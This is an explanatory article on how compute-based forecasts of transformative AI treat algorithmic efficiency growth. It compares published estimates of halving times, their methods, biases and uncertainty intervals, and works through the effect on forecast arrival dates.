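# Algorithmic efficiency growth assumptions in effective-compute forecasts of transformative AI

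## What does the algorithmic efficiency rate do in a compute-based forecast?

A compute-based forecast of transformative AI (TAI) is an estimate of the year in which developers will have enough computing power to train an AI system whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication of two numbers. Forecasters first guess how many FLOP the training would take with the algorithms of some reference year. Then they project how fast budgets, chips and algorithms will improve, and look for the year in which the available compute, adjusted for better algorithms, exceeds that guess.

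In a compute-based forecast, the algorithmic efficiency rate is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. At a rate of 2×, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train last year can be matched this year with half as much. Algorithmic progress is harder to track than chips and data centres, which can be counted, and forecasters have badly misjudged it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews two well-known forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson and finds that both were close on spending and hardware prices. Both expected algorithmic efficiency to grow 30% a year, but the retrospective puts the actual figure at 200%.

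### Why better algorithms count as extra compute

Training is a long process of trial and error. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of speech recognition. The model receives a recording, guesses the words, gets the right answer and adjusts itself slightly, and it repeats this millions of times. Each attempt takes more compute if the model is bigger or the task takes longer to try. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest run it knows of, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. According to its *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

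Scaling laws are empirical patterns in which a model's error falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and training data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so scaling laws also relate compute to performance. Forecasters can extrapolate that relationship to training runs that haven't happened yet.

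The version that most forecasters use comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error in predicting the next piece of text, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms are the error from having a finite model and finite data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The compute for the run is about 6 × N × D.

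If a new training method reaches the same error with a third of the compute, a developer who adopts it and keeps the same compute budget will reach a capability that previously required three times as much compute. For predicting capability, the method is therefore equivalent to tripling training compute, which is why Epoch AI's introduction to the subject defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

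*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) builds the same idea into the scaling law. It replaces N and D with "effective" parameters and "effective" data, which grow exponentially from a reference date even if the actual N and D stay fixed. Effective compute is calculated from the two, and its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Better data raises effective compute just as better algorithms do, so "algorithmic" is a loose label for the rate.

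The idea is a few years older than that. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated how much compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to reach the capabilities of 2018. Over those six years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet, the landmark image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 25. Because developers had more compute and each unit did more, they multiplied the two trends to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They flagged this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper. For language models between 2014 and 2023, Ho and colleagues multiply a roughly million-fold rise in physical compute by a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency to get a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. They warn that they did not directly observe an efficiency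 gain as large as 22,000-fold anywhere in their data.

The measure only has meaning relative to a reference year. Davidson's report on AI takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy puts the median requirement for AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become 100 times more efficient since then, a developer today needs 10³⁴ physical FLOP, and comparing the 2020 figure directly with a current training run overstates the gap by a factor of 100. Using a single efficiency number also assumes that the curve moves left by the same distance everywhere. Epoch's introduction points out that a new method may also change the slope, in which case the gain depends on how much compute one uses.

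### From effective compute to a date

With effective compute in hand the forecast itself is short:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since the reference year

TAI counts as reachable in the first year that effective compute exceeds the compute requirement. A forecasting model that Epoch AI published in 2023 multiplies the dollars spent on the largest training run by the FLOP each dollar buys and by an algorithmic multiplier, then compares the product with the requirement. Because the requirement is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, the model draws it and the other inputs from probability distributions and repeats the calculation many times.

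Researchers quote the efficiency rate in three units. The halving time is how long the compute needed for a fixed performance takes to halve. The yearly factor is the improvement over twelve months. Forecasters mostly prefer orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, where one OOM is a factor of ten. A halving time of h months gives a yearly factor of 2^(12/h). The base-10 logarithm of that factor is the rate in OOM per year, about 3.6/h.

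| Halving time | Yearly factor | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10× | 1.00 |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 0.45 |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 0.23 |
| 32 months | 1.3× | 0.11 |

Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of roughly eight months for language models. Hernandez and Brown estimated 16 months for image classifiers, and 32 months is close to the 30% annual growth in older forecasts. Percentages can mislead, since growth of 200% a year is a factor of 3, not 2. The last column is the easiest to calculate with, because doubling the halving time halves the OOM rate, which isn't obvious from 2.8× and 1.7×, and the OOM rates of different inputs add.

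That addition gives the arrival time. Let c be the yearly growth of physical compute in OOM and a the yearly growth of efficiency in OOM. Take today as the reference year, so that the efficiency gain starts at 1. After t years, effective compute has risen by c×t OOM from more hardware and by a×t from better algorithms, (c + a)×t in all. Call G the gap, also in OOM, between the largest training run today and the requirement. TAI becomes reachable when (c + a)×t = G, which means

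t = G / (c + a)

Davidson also divides distance by speed, but for a different interval, the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He guesses that this interval spans 4 OOM of effective compute. In a simple calculation, he assumes that AI doesn't help with the research and gets an average speed of about 0.5 OOM a year, so the interval would last 8 years.

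If effective compute must grow by 6 orders of magnitude (OOM), or a million-fold, and physical compute grows 4× (0.60 OOM) a year, the wait depends on how quickly algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result. An 8-month halving time adds 0.45 OOM a year, for a total of 1.05 OOM, and the wait is about 5.7 years. With a 16-month halving time it is 7.2 years, and with no algorithmic progress it is 10. The choice between these two published rates therefore moves the date by a year and a half, and algorithmic progress at the faster rate shortens the wait by a little over four years.

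The effect is asymmetric because a is in the denominator. Starting from the 8-month rate, adding 0.2 OOM a year brings the date forward by about 0.9 years, while subtracting 0.2 delays it by about 1.3. A forecaster who is equally unsure in both directions should therefore worry more about having set the rate too high, because that produces the larger error in years.

### Slower hardware growth makes the rate matter more

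Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4× a year through 2025, a little below Epoch's 5× trend for training runs. Even 4× growth may not last, because it came partly from OpenAI taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, which it cannot do indefinitely. Once the leading developers use most of the supply, sustaining 4× growth would mean more than doubling worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion. Growth from longer training runs may also end. Epoch AI estimates that longer training accounts for about a third of the scale-up since 2018, and on current trends run length will reach an economic limit of roughly nine months around 2027. Developers could respond by training on more chips at once.

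The table shows the wait in years for the same 6-OOM gap at several rates of hardware growth. The 2.5× row matches the current growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, according to Epoch's dashboard. The 1.5× row approximates growth if budgets stop growing and developers gain only from improvements in chip performance per dollar.

| Physical compute grows by | 8-month halving | 16-month halving | 32-month halving | No algorithmic progress |
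|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 5.2 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| 4× a year | 5.7 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| 2.5× a year | 7.1 | 9.6 | 11.7 | 15.1 |
| 1.5× a year | 9.6 | 14.9 | 20.8 | 34.1 |

Going from an 8-month to a 32-month halving time adds a little over two years to the wait in the top row and more than eleven in the bottom row. The effect is larger in the bottom row because algorithms supply a larger share of the total speed, a/(c + a). At 4× compute growth and an 8-month halving time, that share is 43%, so a 10% lower algorithmic rate lengthens the wait by roughly 4%. At 1.5× growth, the share is 72%, and the same error lengthens an already longer wait by about 7%. If compute stopped growing, halving a would double the wait.

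In the table c and a are independent, but in practice they may not be, because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the pace of algorithmic discovery as a function of the compute available for experiments and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In this model, after a short adjustment, the growth rate of algorithms settles at a constant multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute, so if growth in experimental compute halves, algorithmic growth eventually halves too.

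In the worked example, if hardware growth falls from 4× to 2× a year and the algorithmic halving time stays at 8 months, the wait rises from 5.7 to 8.0 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, to a 16-month halving time, the wait rises to 11.4 years.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to a different quantity, the length of software task that AI agents can complete. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, it predicts that agents will succeed half the time on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes a link from experiments to algorithmic progress, which they call contestable because it treats compute, not research labour (human or AI), as the limit on discovery. Their experiments on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families don't test this assumption. They test how capability rises with compute when the algorithms are the same.

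### Compute as the only bottleneck

The framework rests on a large simplification, which Karnofsky states as "computing power is the bottleneck". It assumes that TAI would probably follow if someone could pay for all the training compute. Any other obstacle must be reflected in G or a, or the forecast omits it. Karnofsky's examples of what gets left out include hiring researchers, running experiments and, perhaps hardest, finding a way to give the system an enormous number of tries at the task that matters. This is simple enough when the task is to predict the next word of a text, but it is much less clear how to arrange a million attempts at a year-long research project. Davidson's report includes compute and software as inputs but not data or training environments, and it ignores the lag between developing a system and deploying it.

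A deeper worry is that a new idea may not always have an equivalent in compute. Hernandez and Brown note in passing that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could easily have taken a thousand times the compute or more. For brute-force search, the equivalent figure is astronomical and may not mean much. If TAI needs an idea of that sort, then G, measured with today's algorithms, is so large that no plausible value of a yields a date. The forecast would instead have to model when the idea arrives, and a smooth yearly rate is a poor way to do that.

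People who defend the framework do not usually claim that compute is the only factor. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* claims that the availability of useful compute matters more than any other factor. Karnofsky adds that the simplification can also make a forecast too late, because someone may find a far cheaper route than brute-force training, or combine many specialised systems. On balance, he suspects that Cotra's forecast is too late rather than too early. On missing ideas, he replies that if money, talent and computing power are plentiful and one weakness holds up progress, a great many people will work on it and may well fix it over several decades. This reply is weaker for a forecast of TAI by 2030, which leaves them only a few years. According to Karnofsky, Cotra's own report describes its method as likely to be too aggressive over the next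 few years.

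## Where does the eight-month halving time come from?

The eight-month halving time comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted a scaling law with a time trend to test scores from a few hundred language models. Other people had trained these models, at scales of their own choosing. Ho and colleagues used statistics because earlier researchers had run into difficulties measuring efficiency more directly, by training old and new systems to the same level of performance.

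### Retraining image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute successive image models needed to reach a fixed accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The target was 79.1%, the score AlexNet reached in their own training run, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses. They then trained later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each one used before it matched AlexNet. EfficientNet, a 2019 design for which they used its developers' figures, needed 44 times less compute, which means the compute required halved roughly every 16 months over seven years. Most of the reduction came from EfficientNet needing 22 times fewer passes over the training images, and each pass also used half as much compute.

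Small choices changed this result considerably. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if Hernandez and Brown had stopped it there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. When they smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much a model adjusts at each step, the measured efficiency of newer designs often rose by a factor of two to four. The rate of improvement also depended on the task. For machine translation, they found a 61-fold gain in three years, a halving every six months.

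In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) raised a more basic objection, that the halving time depends on the accuracy target. An old method can reach an easy target with modestly more compute, so new methods don't look much better. But it may be unable to reach a hard target with any amount of compute, which makes the gain look almost infinite. They calculated a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy (counting only the model's first guess), 6.7 months for 80%, and less than a month for 88%.

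They therefore dropped the single target and fitted one formula to 124 ImageNet models at the scale their developers had used. In this formula, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, which both grow with the calendar year. The mean halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing about 2.5× per year, with a range from 1.4× to 10×.

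The eight-month halving time is almost twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference to the low AlexNet target, and add that rebuilding an old model with modern software gives it some of the progress being measured. Hernandez and Brown concede part of the software point, since their version of AlexNet had better starting values than the original. The low target is a weaker explanation. AlexNet's first guess is right around 63% of the time, and Erdil and Besiroglu's own halving time for a 60% target is still under eight months. Hernandez and Brown also got 17 months for a harder target, the accuracy of the later ResNet-50 model. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models and method.

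Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too little data to estimate a rate for each year, and most of it came from later years. They warn that their result is not evidence that progress was constant.

### Fitting one curve to 231 language models

Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, adapted the method to text. They measured performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss L. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely options for the next piece of text. Researchers have reported perplexity for years on the same few collections, two versions of WikiText (drawn from Wikipedia) and the older Penn Treebank, so Ho and colleagues could build one dataset covering 2012 to 2023.

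The team gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. For 231 models, they had the data the fit requires: test score, publication date, number of parameters N and amount of training data D. They kept at most three models from any one paper so that a lab that published many near-identical variants would not dominate.

They then fitted the Chinchilla law with effective parameters and effective data, which written out is

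L = (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

where t is the time in years since the reference date. The constants α and β describe how quickly error falls as developers add parameters and data. The other two, α_year and β_year, describe how quickly error falls from one year to the next when N and D stay the same. The team left out the irreducible error E because their data could not pin it down, and in a separate check they found that including it made little difference to the halving time.

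The time trend picks up anything that makes a later model better than its size would predict. This includes new architectures and training methods, but also cleaner data, longer context and changes in how researchers score the tests. Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer context alone could have been 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

The team chose its formula after comparing about 90 variants. For each one, they left out one model at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing score. The preferred variant explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out scores. Variants in which α and β change over time did nearly as well, so it isn't possible to tell from the data whether new algorithms shift the whole curve, as effective compute assumes, or change its slope.

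### From the fitted constants to a halving time

To get a halving time, one asks how much extra data or how many extra parameters would lower the error as much as a year of progress does. In the first preprint, from March 2024, β is 0.040 and β_year is 0.036. A year of progress therefore shrinks the data term by a factor of e^(−0.036), or about 3.5%. To achieve the same reduction with data alone, a developer would have to multiply the dataset by

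e^(0.036/0.040) = e^0.9 ≈ 2.5

For parameters, the preprint gives α = 0.068 and α_year = 0.004, so a year of progress is worth only about 6% more parameters. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply to about 2.6× a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by the sum of the two ratios (0.69/0.96) gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months because they refit the formula to 100 random resamples of the dataset and take the median.

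The calculation divides one small number by another, so slight changes in the fit have large effects. In Ho and colleagues' version for the NeurIPS conference later that year, β falls to 0.030 and β_year rises slightly to 0.038. With these values, a year of progress is equivalent to about 3.5 times more data, and the median halving time from the same formula drops to 6.1 months.

The fit also gives much stronger evidence that progress happened than it does about whether the progress came from better use of parameters or of data. In the preprint, neither α_year nor β_year is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Resamples that show more progress in the use of parameters show less in the use of data, and the sum of the two is positive in about 95% of resamples. The central estimates put almost all the progress in the data term, which doesn't separate better algorithms from better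 text.

### How much of the gain came from scale

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide the improvement in perplexity between scale and algorithms. The two effects interact, so a better algorithm helps by a different amount depending on whether it is added before or after the extra compute. Shapley values account for this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. Between pairs of well-known models, scaling up parameters and data accounts for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%.

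The share of improvement due to algorithms shrinks over time. In the published version, better use of data accounts for 44% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network, the older type of language model, to one from 2016. It accounts for only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models) to GPT-3. Forecasts depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, though, which need not have fallen. Developers began to scale compute much faster around 2018, which would reduce the share due to algorithms even if algorithms improved as quickly as before. To look for a change in the rate, the team fitted separate trends before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was slightly faster after nearly every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. The team says the test is too weak to rule out smaller changes.

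"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the transformer had a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6×, with a 90% interval from 4.3× to 34.5×. This means an older architecture would need about 9.6 times as much compute to match it. The gain is equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Epoch AI's summary of the preprint equated the Chinchilla law, a rule for balancing parameters against data, with 8 to 16 months of progress. The published paper gives it a compute-equivalent gain of only 1.25× to 1.6×, or about two to five months of progress at a 7.5-month halving time.

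### Why the interval widened

The preprint gives the halving time as 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The published paper keeps the 8 months but gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Expressed as yearly efficiency gains, the range widened from 1.8×–5.3× to 1.5×–64×. A 90% interval from the same estimate would be narrower than the 95% one, so something besides the confidence level must have changed.

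The main change is in what the headline describes. The preprint's 5 to 14 months reflects only the uncertainty within the team's preferred formula. The published 2 to 22 months pools the results of many different formulas, so it also covers doubt about which formula is right. The preprint had a pooled estimate too, though not in its headline, and it was already wide. It combined the ten best fits, where a fit meant a formula together with a setting that discourages extreme constants, so one formula could enter several times. In the published version each formula enters once, with its best setting. The team also went through the data a second time and corrected errors. An appendix gives the new results at 95%, which allows a fair comparison:

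| Estimate | Median halving time | 95% interval | Yearly factor at the median | Range of yearly factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3× |
| Preprint, ten best fits | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 | 2.9× | 1.6×–256× |
| Published, preferred formula | 6.1 months | 2.4–14.8 | 3.9× | 1.8×–32× |
| Published, all formulas | 7.5 months | 0.9–24.6 | 3.0× | 1.4×–10,000× |

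The fast ends of the intervals are not credible, and Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of them and report them for transparency. The slow ends vary little, from 1.4× to 1.8× a year across all four rows. With a gap of 6 OOM and physical compute growing 4× a year, the preprint's headline interval gives a wait of 4.5 to 7.0 years, and the published one gives 2.5 to 7.8 years. Most of the added uncertainty is towards earlier dates, and it comes from those fast halving times.

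Two of the paper's own checks show how much the central estimate can change. One varies the definition of training data. The main fit counts each text once, however often the model trains on it. Counting repeats in various ways gives median halving times between 1.7 and 5.8 months instead of 6.1, and in one case no statistically significant progress. The team argues against the crudest version, which gives the hundredth pass over a text as much weight as the first.

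The other check doesn't use the formula. It compares a known model with later models that reach about the same perplexity and measures how much less compute they used. In the published version, this gives a halving time of 11.7 months at the level of Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, and 16.6 months at the level of ALiBi, a later one. Those are yearly factors of 2.0× and 1.7×, well below the 3× from the pooled fits. The preprint had found 14.9 months at Megatron-LM's level but 5.9 at GPT-2's. Ho and colleagues don't rely on this method because few later models qualify and the result depends on the reference model, a problem Erdil and Besiroglu had also found with ImageNet targets. Still, a forecaster who prefers simple evidence has some reason to lean towards a slower rate than the headline rate.

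### When better labs choose different amounts of compute

In the formula, every model published on the same date has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can't be literally true, since it would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year. Because the dataset records scale but not algorithm quality, differences between labs bias the estimate if they are related to scale. They probably are, since a lab can test its algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use.

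If labs with better algorithms also train on more data, perhaps because good engineering teams are good at both, then a lab with twice the data has a lower loss partly because of its algorithms. The fit attributes the whole difference to data, so the estimate of β is too high. A year of algorithmic progress then looks equivalent to a smaller increase in data than it really is, and the estimated rate of progress is too low.

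Labs with better algorithms might instead use less data. Whitfill imagines Anthropic with algorithms so good that it can beat xAI's massive dataset with a modest one. If Anthropic only wanted the leading model, it would have no reason to scale further. Comparisons within a year would then make large datasets appear to improve performance little, so the estimate of β would be too low and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too high. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which case is closer to the truth.

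Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. He set the true rate at 45% a year, about half of what they had found, and generated artificial losses with hidden differences in algorithm quality. He then ran the estimate 1,000 times for each level of correlation between quality and dataset size. The true 45% was estimated as 16.5% at a correlation of +0.5 and as 93% at −0.5. These percentages are continuously compounded, so a true halving time of about 18 months would be estimated as about 50 months at +0.5 and about 9 months at −0.5, which is close to the published estimate. Whitfill cautions against taking the exact size of these errors seriously, because it depends on how much he assumed labs differ.

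Controlled experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm the same put β at around 0.37. Ho and colleagues' value is lower, about 0.04, as one would expect if better labs used less data. Since the rate is β_year divided by β, Whitfill calculates that the published rate may be about nine times too high, in which case the halving time would be about six years instead of eight months. He calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

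Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap and explained it differently. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4×10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over that range, the Chinchilla curve has nearly the same slope as an older scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues, which also has a small exponent, about 0.05.

Whitfill's own formulas also make the factor of nine hard to accept in full. The fit splits a single observed decline in loss between dataset growth and the passage of time. If data reduces loss more than estimated, algorithms account for less of the decline, so β_year has to change along with β. Dividing by nine ignores this and is exact only if datasets didn't grow. If selection bias explained the entire gap between 0.04 and 0.37, dataset growth of a little over 10% a year would account for all of the decline, and faster growth would mean that algorithms had got worse. Datasets grew much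 faster than that between 2012 and 2023. Selection bias may well inflate the estimate of algorithmic progress, but it can't fully explain the low β in Whitfill's simplified model.

The published intervals are wide, but they don't account for this bias, because resampling the same models reproduces it each time. Hernandez and Brown mostly avoided it in their retraining experiments, because they compared designs on a common task and didn't have to infer the value of compute from other labs' choices. Whitfill recommends more experiments of that kind, with compute or algorithms assigned at random. Failing that, he suggests looking for events that changed how much compute labs used without changing the quality of their algorithms.

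### What the eight months cover

The eight-month figure applies to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and is based on how well the model predicts Wikipedia articles and similar prose. It does not directly measure whether a model can write software or solve mathematics problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimates the rate of algorithmic progress from capability benchmarks.

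Ho and colleagues exclude everything that happens after pre-training, including fine-tuning, prompting a model to reason step by step, and letting it search through possible answers. These methods can greatly improve performance on practical tasks with little extra compute, so a forecast that uses only the eight-month rate omits a source of progress. They also exclude models that look up text while they answer, compressed models, and models trained on the outputs of other models (distillation), because these scale differently. The fit can't reliably measure the effect of most individual innovations, which requires experiments that add or remove one change at a time.

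The trend is also limited by the range of scales it covers. Most of the models fall in a range whose upper end is some 50,000 times smaller than Grok 4's training run. Ho and colleagues expect some innovations to lose their value as models grow, and others to help only at large scale. They used the fitted trend to describe the past and left open whether future progress would be slower, because researchers have already found the easy improvements, or faster, because more people and money now go into finding new ones.

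## What do newer estimates of the rate say?

Recent summaries give widely different rates of algorithmic efficiency growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study and gives roughly 2× to 6× a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60×. The higher figures come from work published since December 2025. Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time, about 3× a year, describes pre-training up to 2023. The newer studies cover more recent models, and most score them on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Those scores reflect some of the gains from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour and reasoning.

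Some estimates also measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that a model has already reached. Others measure frontier progress, which is the rise in the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. A TAI forecast needs an estimate of frontier progress, because no existing model has the capability being forecast.

Distillation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer might match the resulting model with 10²⁴ FLOP by training a smaller model on its outputs. But as Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's introduction to distillation, the technique doesn't let anyone get a better model out of 10²⁵ FLOP. A forecaster who entered the tenfold reduction in compute in t = G/(c + a) would count one OOM of progress towards TAI when there had been none. Catch-up progress is the right measure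 for *The Closing Window*, which is about people training dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%. To get a longer series, the team behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put models and benchmarks on a common scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

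C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

They then related capability to training compute F:

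C = k × log F + b

The logarithm is natural. The constant k measures how much capability extra compute brings, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate k, the team needed models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. They had enough data for three such families, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 to capability.

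With k fixed, each model's b follows from its capability and compute. Among models at the frontier of capability, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply F by

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This is the paper's central estimate of 6× a year. It depends heavily on which LLaMA family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
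|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute adds little capability, its growth explains less of the observed improvement, so the yearly rise in b is larger. The formula then divides that larger number by a smaller k and takes the exponential of the result. The team is more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it, so the full range runs from 1× to 50×.

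Estimating k from every model with known compute, instead of from model families, gives k = 0.22 and a rate of only 2.7× a year. This k is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. Adding release date to the regression raises the rate to 20×, which implies a k of about 0.12. Compute and release date rise together, so it is hard to separate their effects on capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares such estimates to the way economists measure technological progress, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. Any error in the estimated contribution of compute therefore becomes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

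The team also estimated the rate for the most efficient models at each date, those with the highest b, at 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. This would be the better number for a TAI forecast if the leading developers could scale up the most efficient recipes. If those recipes work well only for smaller models, 6× is closer. Including distilled models lowered the central estimate only from 6× to 5×, though the team notes that developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

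### The cheapest model at each level

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the new figures. Its author, Aaron Scher, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His method does not require an estimate of k. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. The slope of the line is the rate at which the required compute fell.

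The median slope was 16× a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. An average using weights that Scher chose by judgement was about 60× a year, a halving time of two months. After considering other evidence, he expects about 20× over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

As a check, he compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with about 7.8×10²³ FLOP of training, an elevenfold reduction that corresponds to more than 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and produced about seven times as much text to complete the index, so some of the saving in training was offset by the extra compute needed to use the model.

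All of this is catch-up progress, as Scher says. Every line starts with a model that has already reached the level in question, and later developers can learn from that model or train on its outputs. The compute estimates for a new model leave out the compute used to train any larger model whose outputs it was trained on. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Scher sees no reason to exclude distilled models, since future developers will also have existing models to learn from. He is right for catch-up, but including them makes his figures a poor guide to frontier progress.

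The estimates of training compute also mostly leave out post-training, so when post-training improves a model's score, the method counts the improvement but not the compute used to achieve it. This hardly matters for older models, whose post-training used little compute, but it matters more for recent reasoning models.

Each line also rests on only a handful of models. At one level of the index, the line implies that compute requirements fell 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted average of Scher's slopes drops from about 60× to about 25×, while the median barely changes. The Rosetta Stone team, who tried a similar method as a check, show how it can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold monthly gain becomes 5¹², or more than 200 million. The gain mostly reflects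 how much compute xAI had spent on Grok 4. The team's version of the method gave rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and they put it in an appendix because they considered it unreliable.

### What all developers gained, and what some kept to themselves

A much lower figure comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They wanted to know whether the leading developers have private techniques or simply use more compute. Their data cover 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They modelled each score as

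logit(score) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The logit converts a percentage into log-odds, so that progress near 0% or 100% is comparable with progress in the middle. The period effect is the average improvement shared across developers at a given amount of compute. The developer effect is a company's lasting advantage over small developers.

Tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 0.789, and at the same compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) were 0.692 ahead of those from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5× a year, which halves the compute needed for the same performance in just under seven months. On a mathematics benchmark,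 the gain between the same periods was 11×, or about 4.4× a year.

The progress behind these yearly figures was uneven. Models from the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, were already 7.8× ahead of those from the first. Taken literally, the regression places all the shared progress before the middle of 2024. This may be partly because Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, for which they had no data on compute used while answering. The dataset would then understate the progress of developers who were turning to reasoning in late 2024.

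The result also depends on which developers and models are in the sample. For 122 models from major developers, the published coefficients imply a shared gain of only 2.2×, or 1.6× a year, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. For the larger half of those models, they imply about 51×, or 11× a year. These large models matter most to forecasters, but there are only 61 of them, and outsiders guessed the compute figures for some of the biggest. Errors in those guesses would make compute look less useful than it is and so inflate the 51× estimate.

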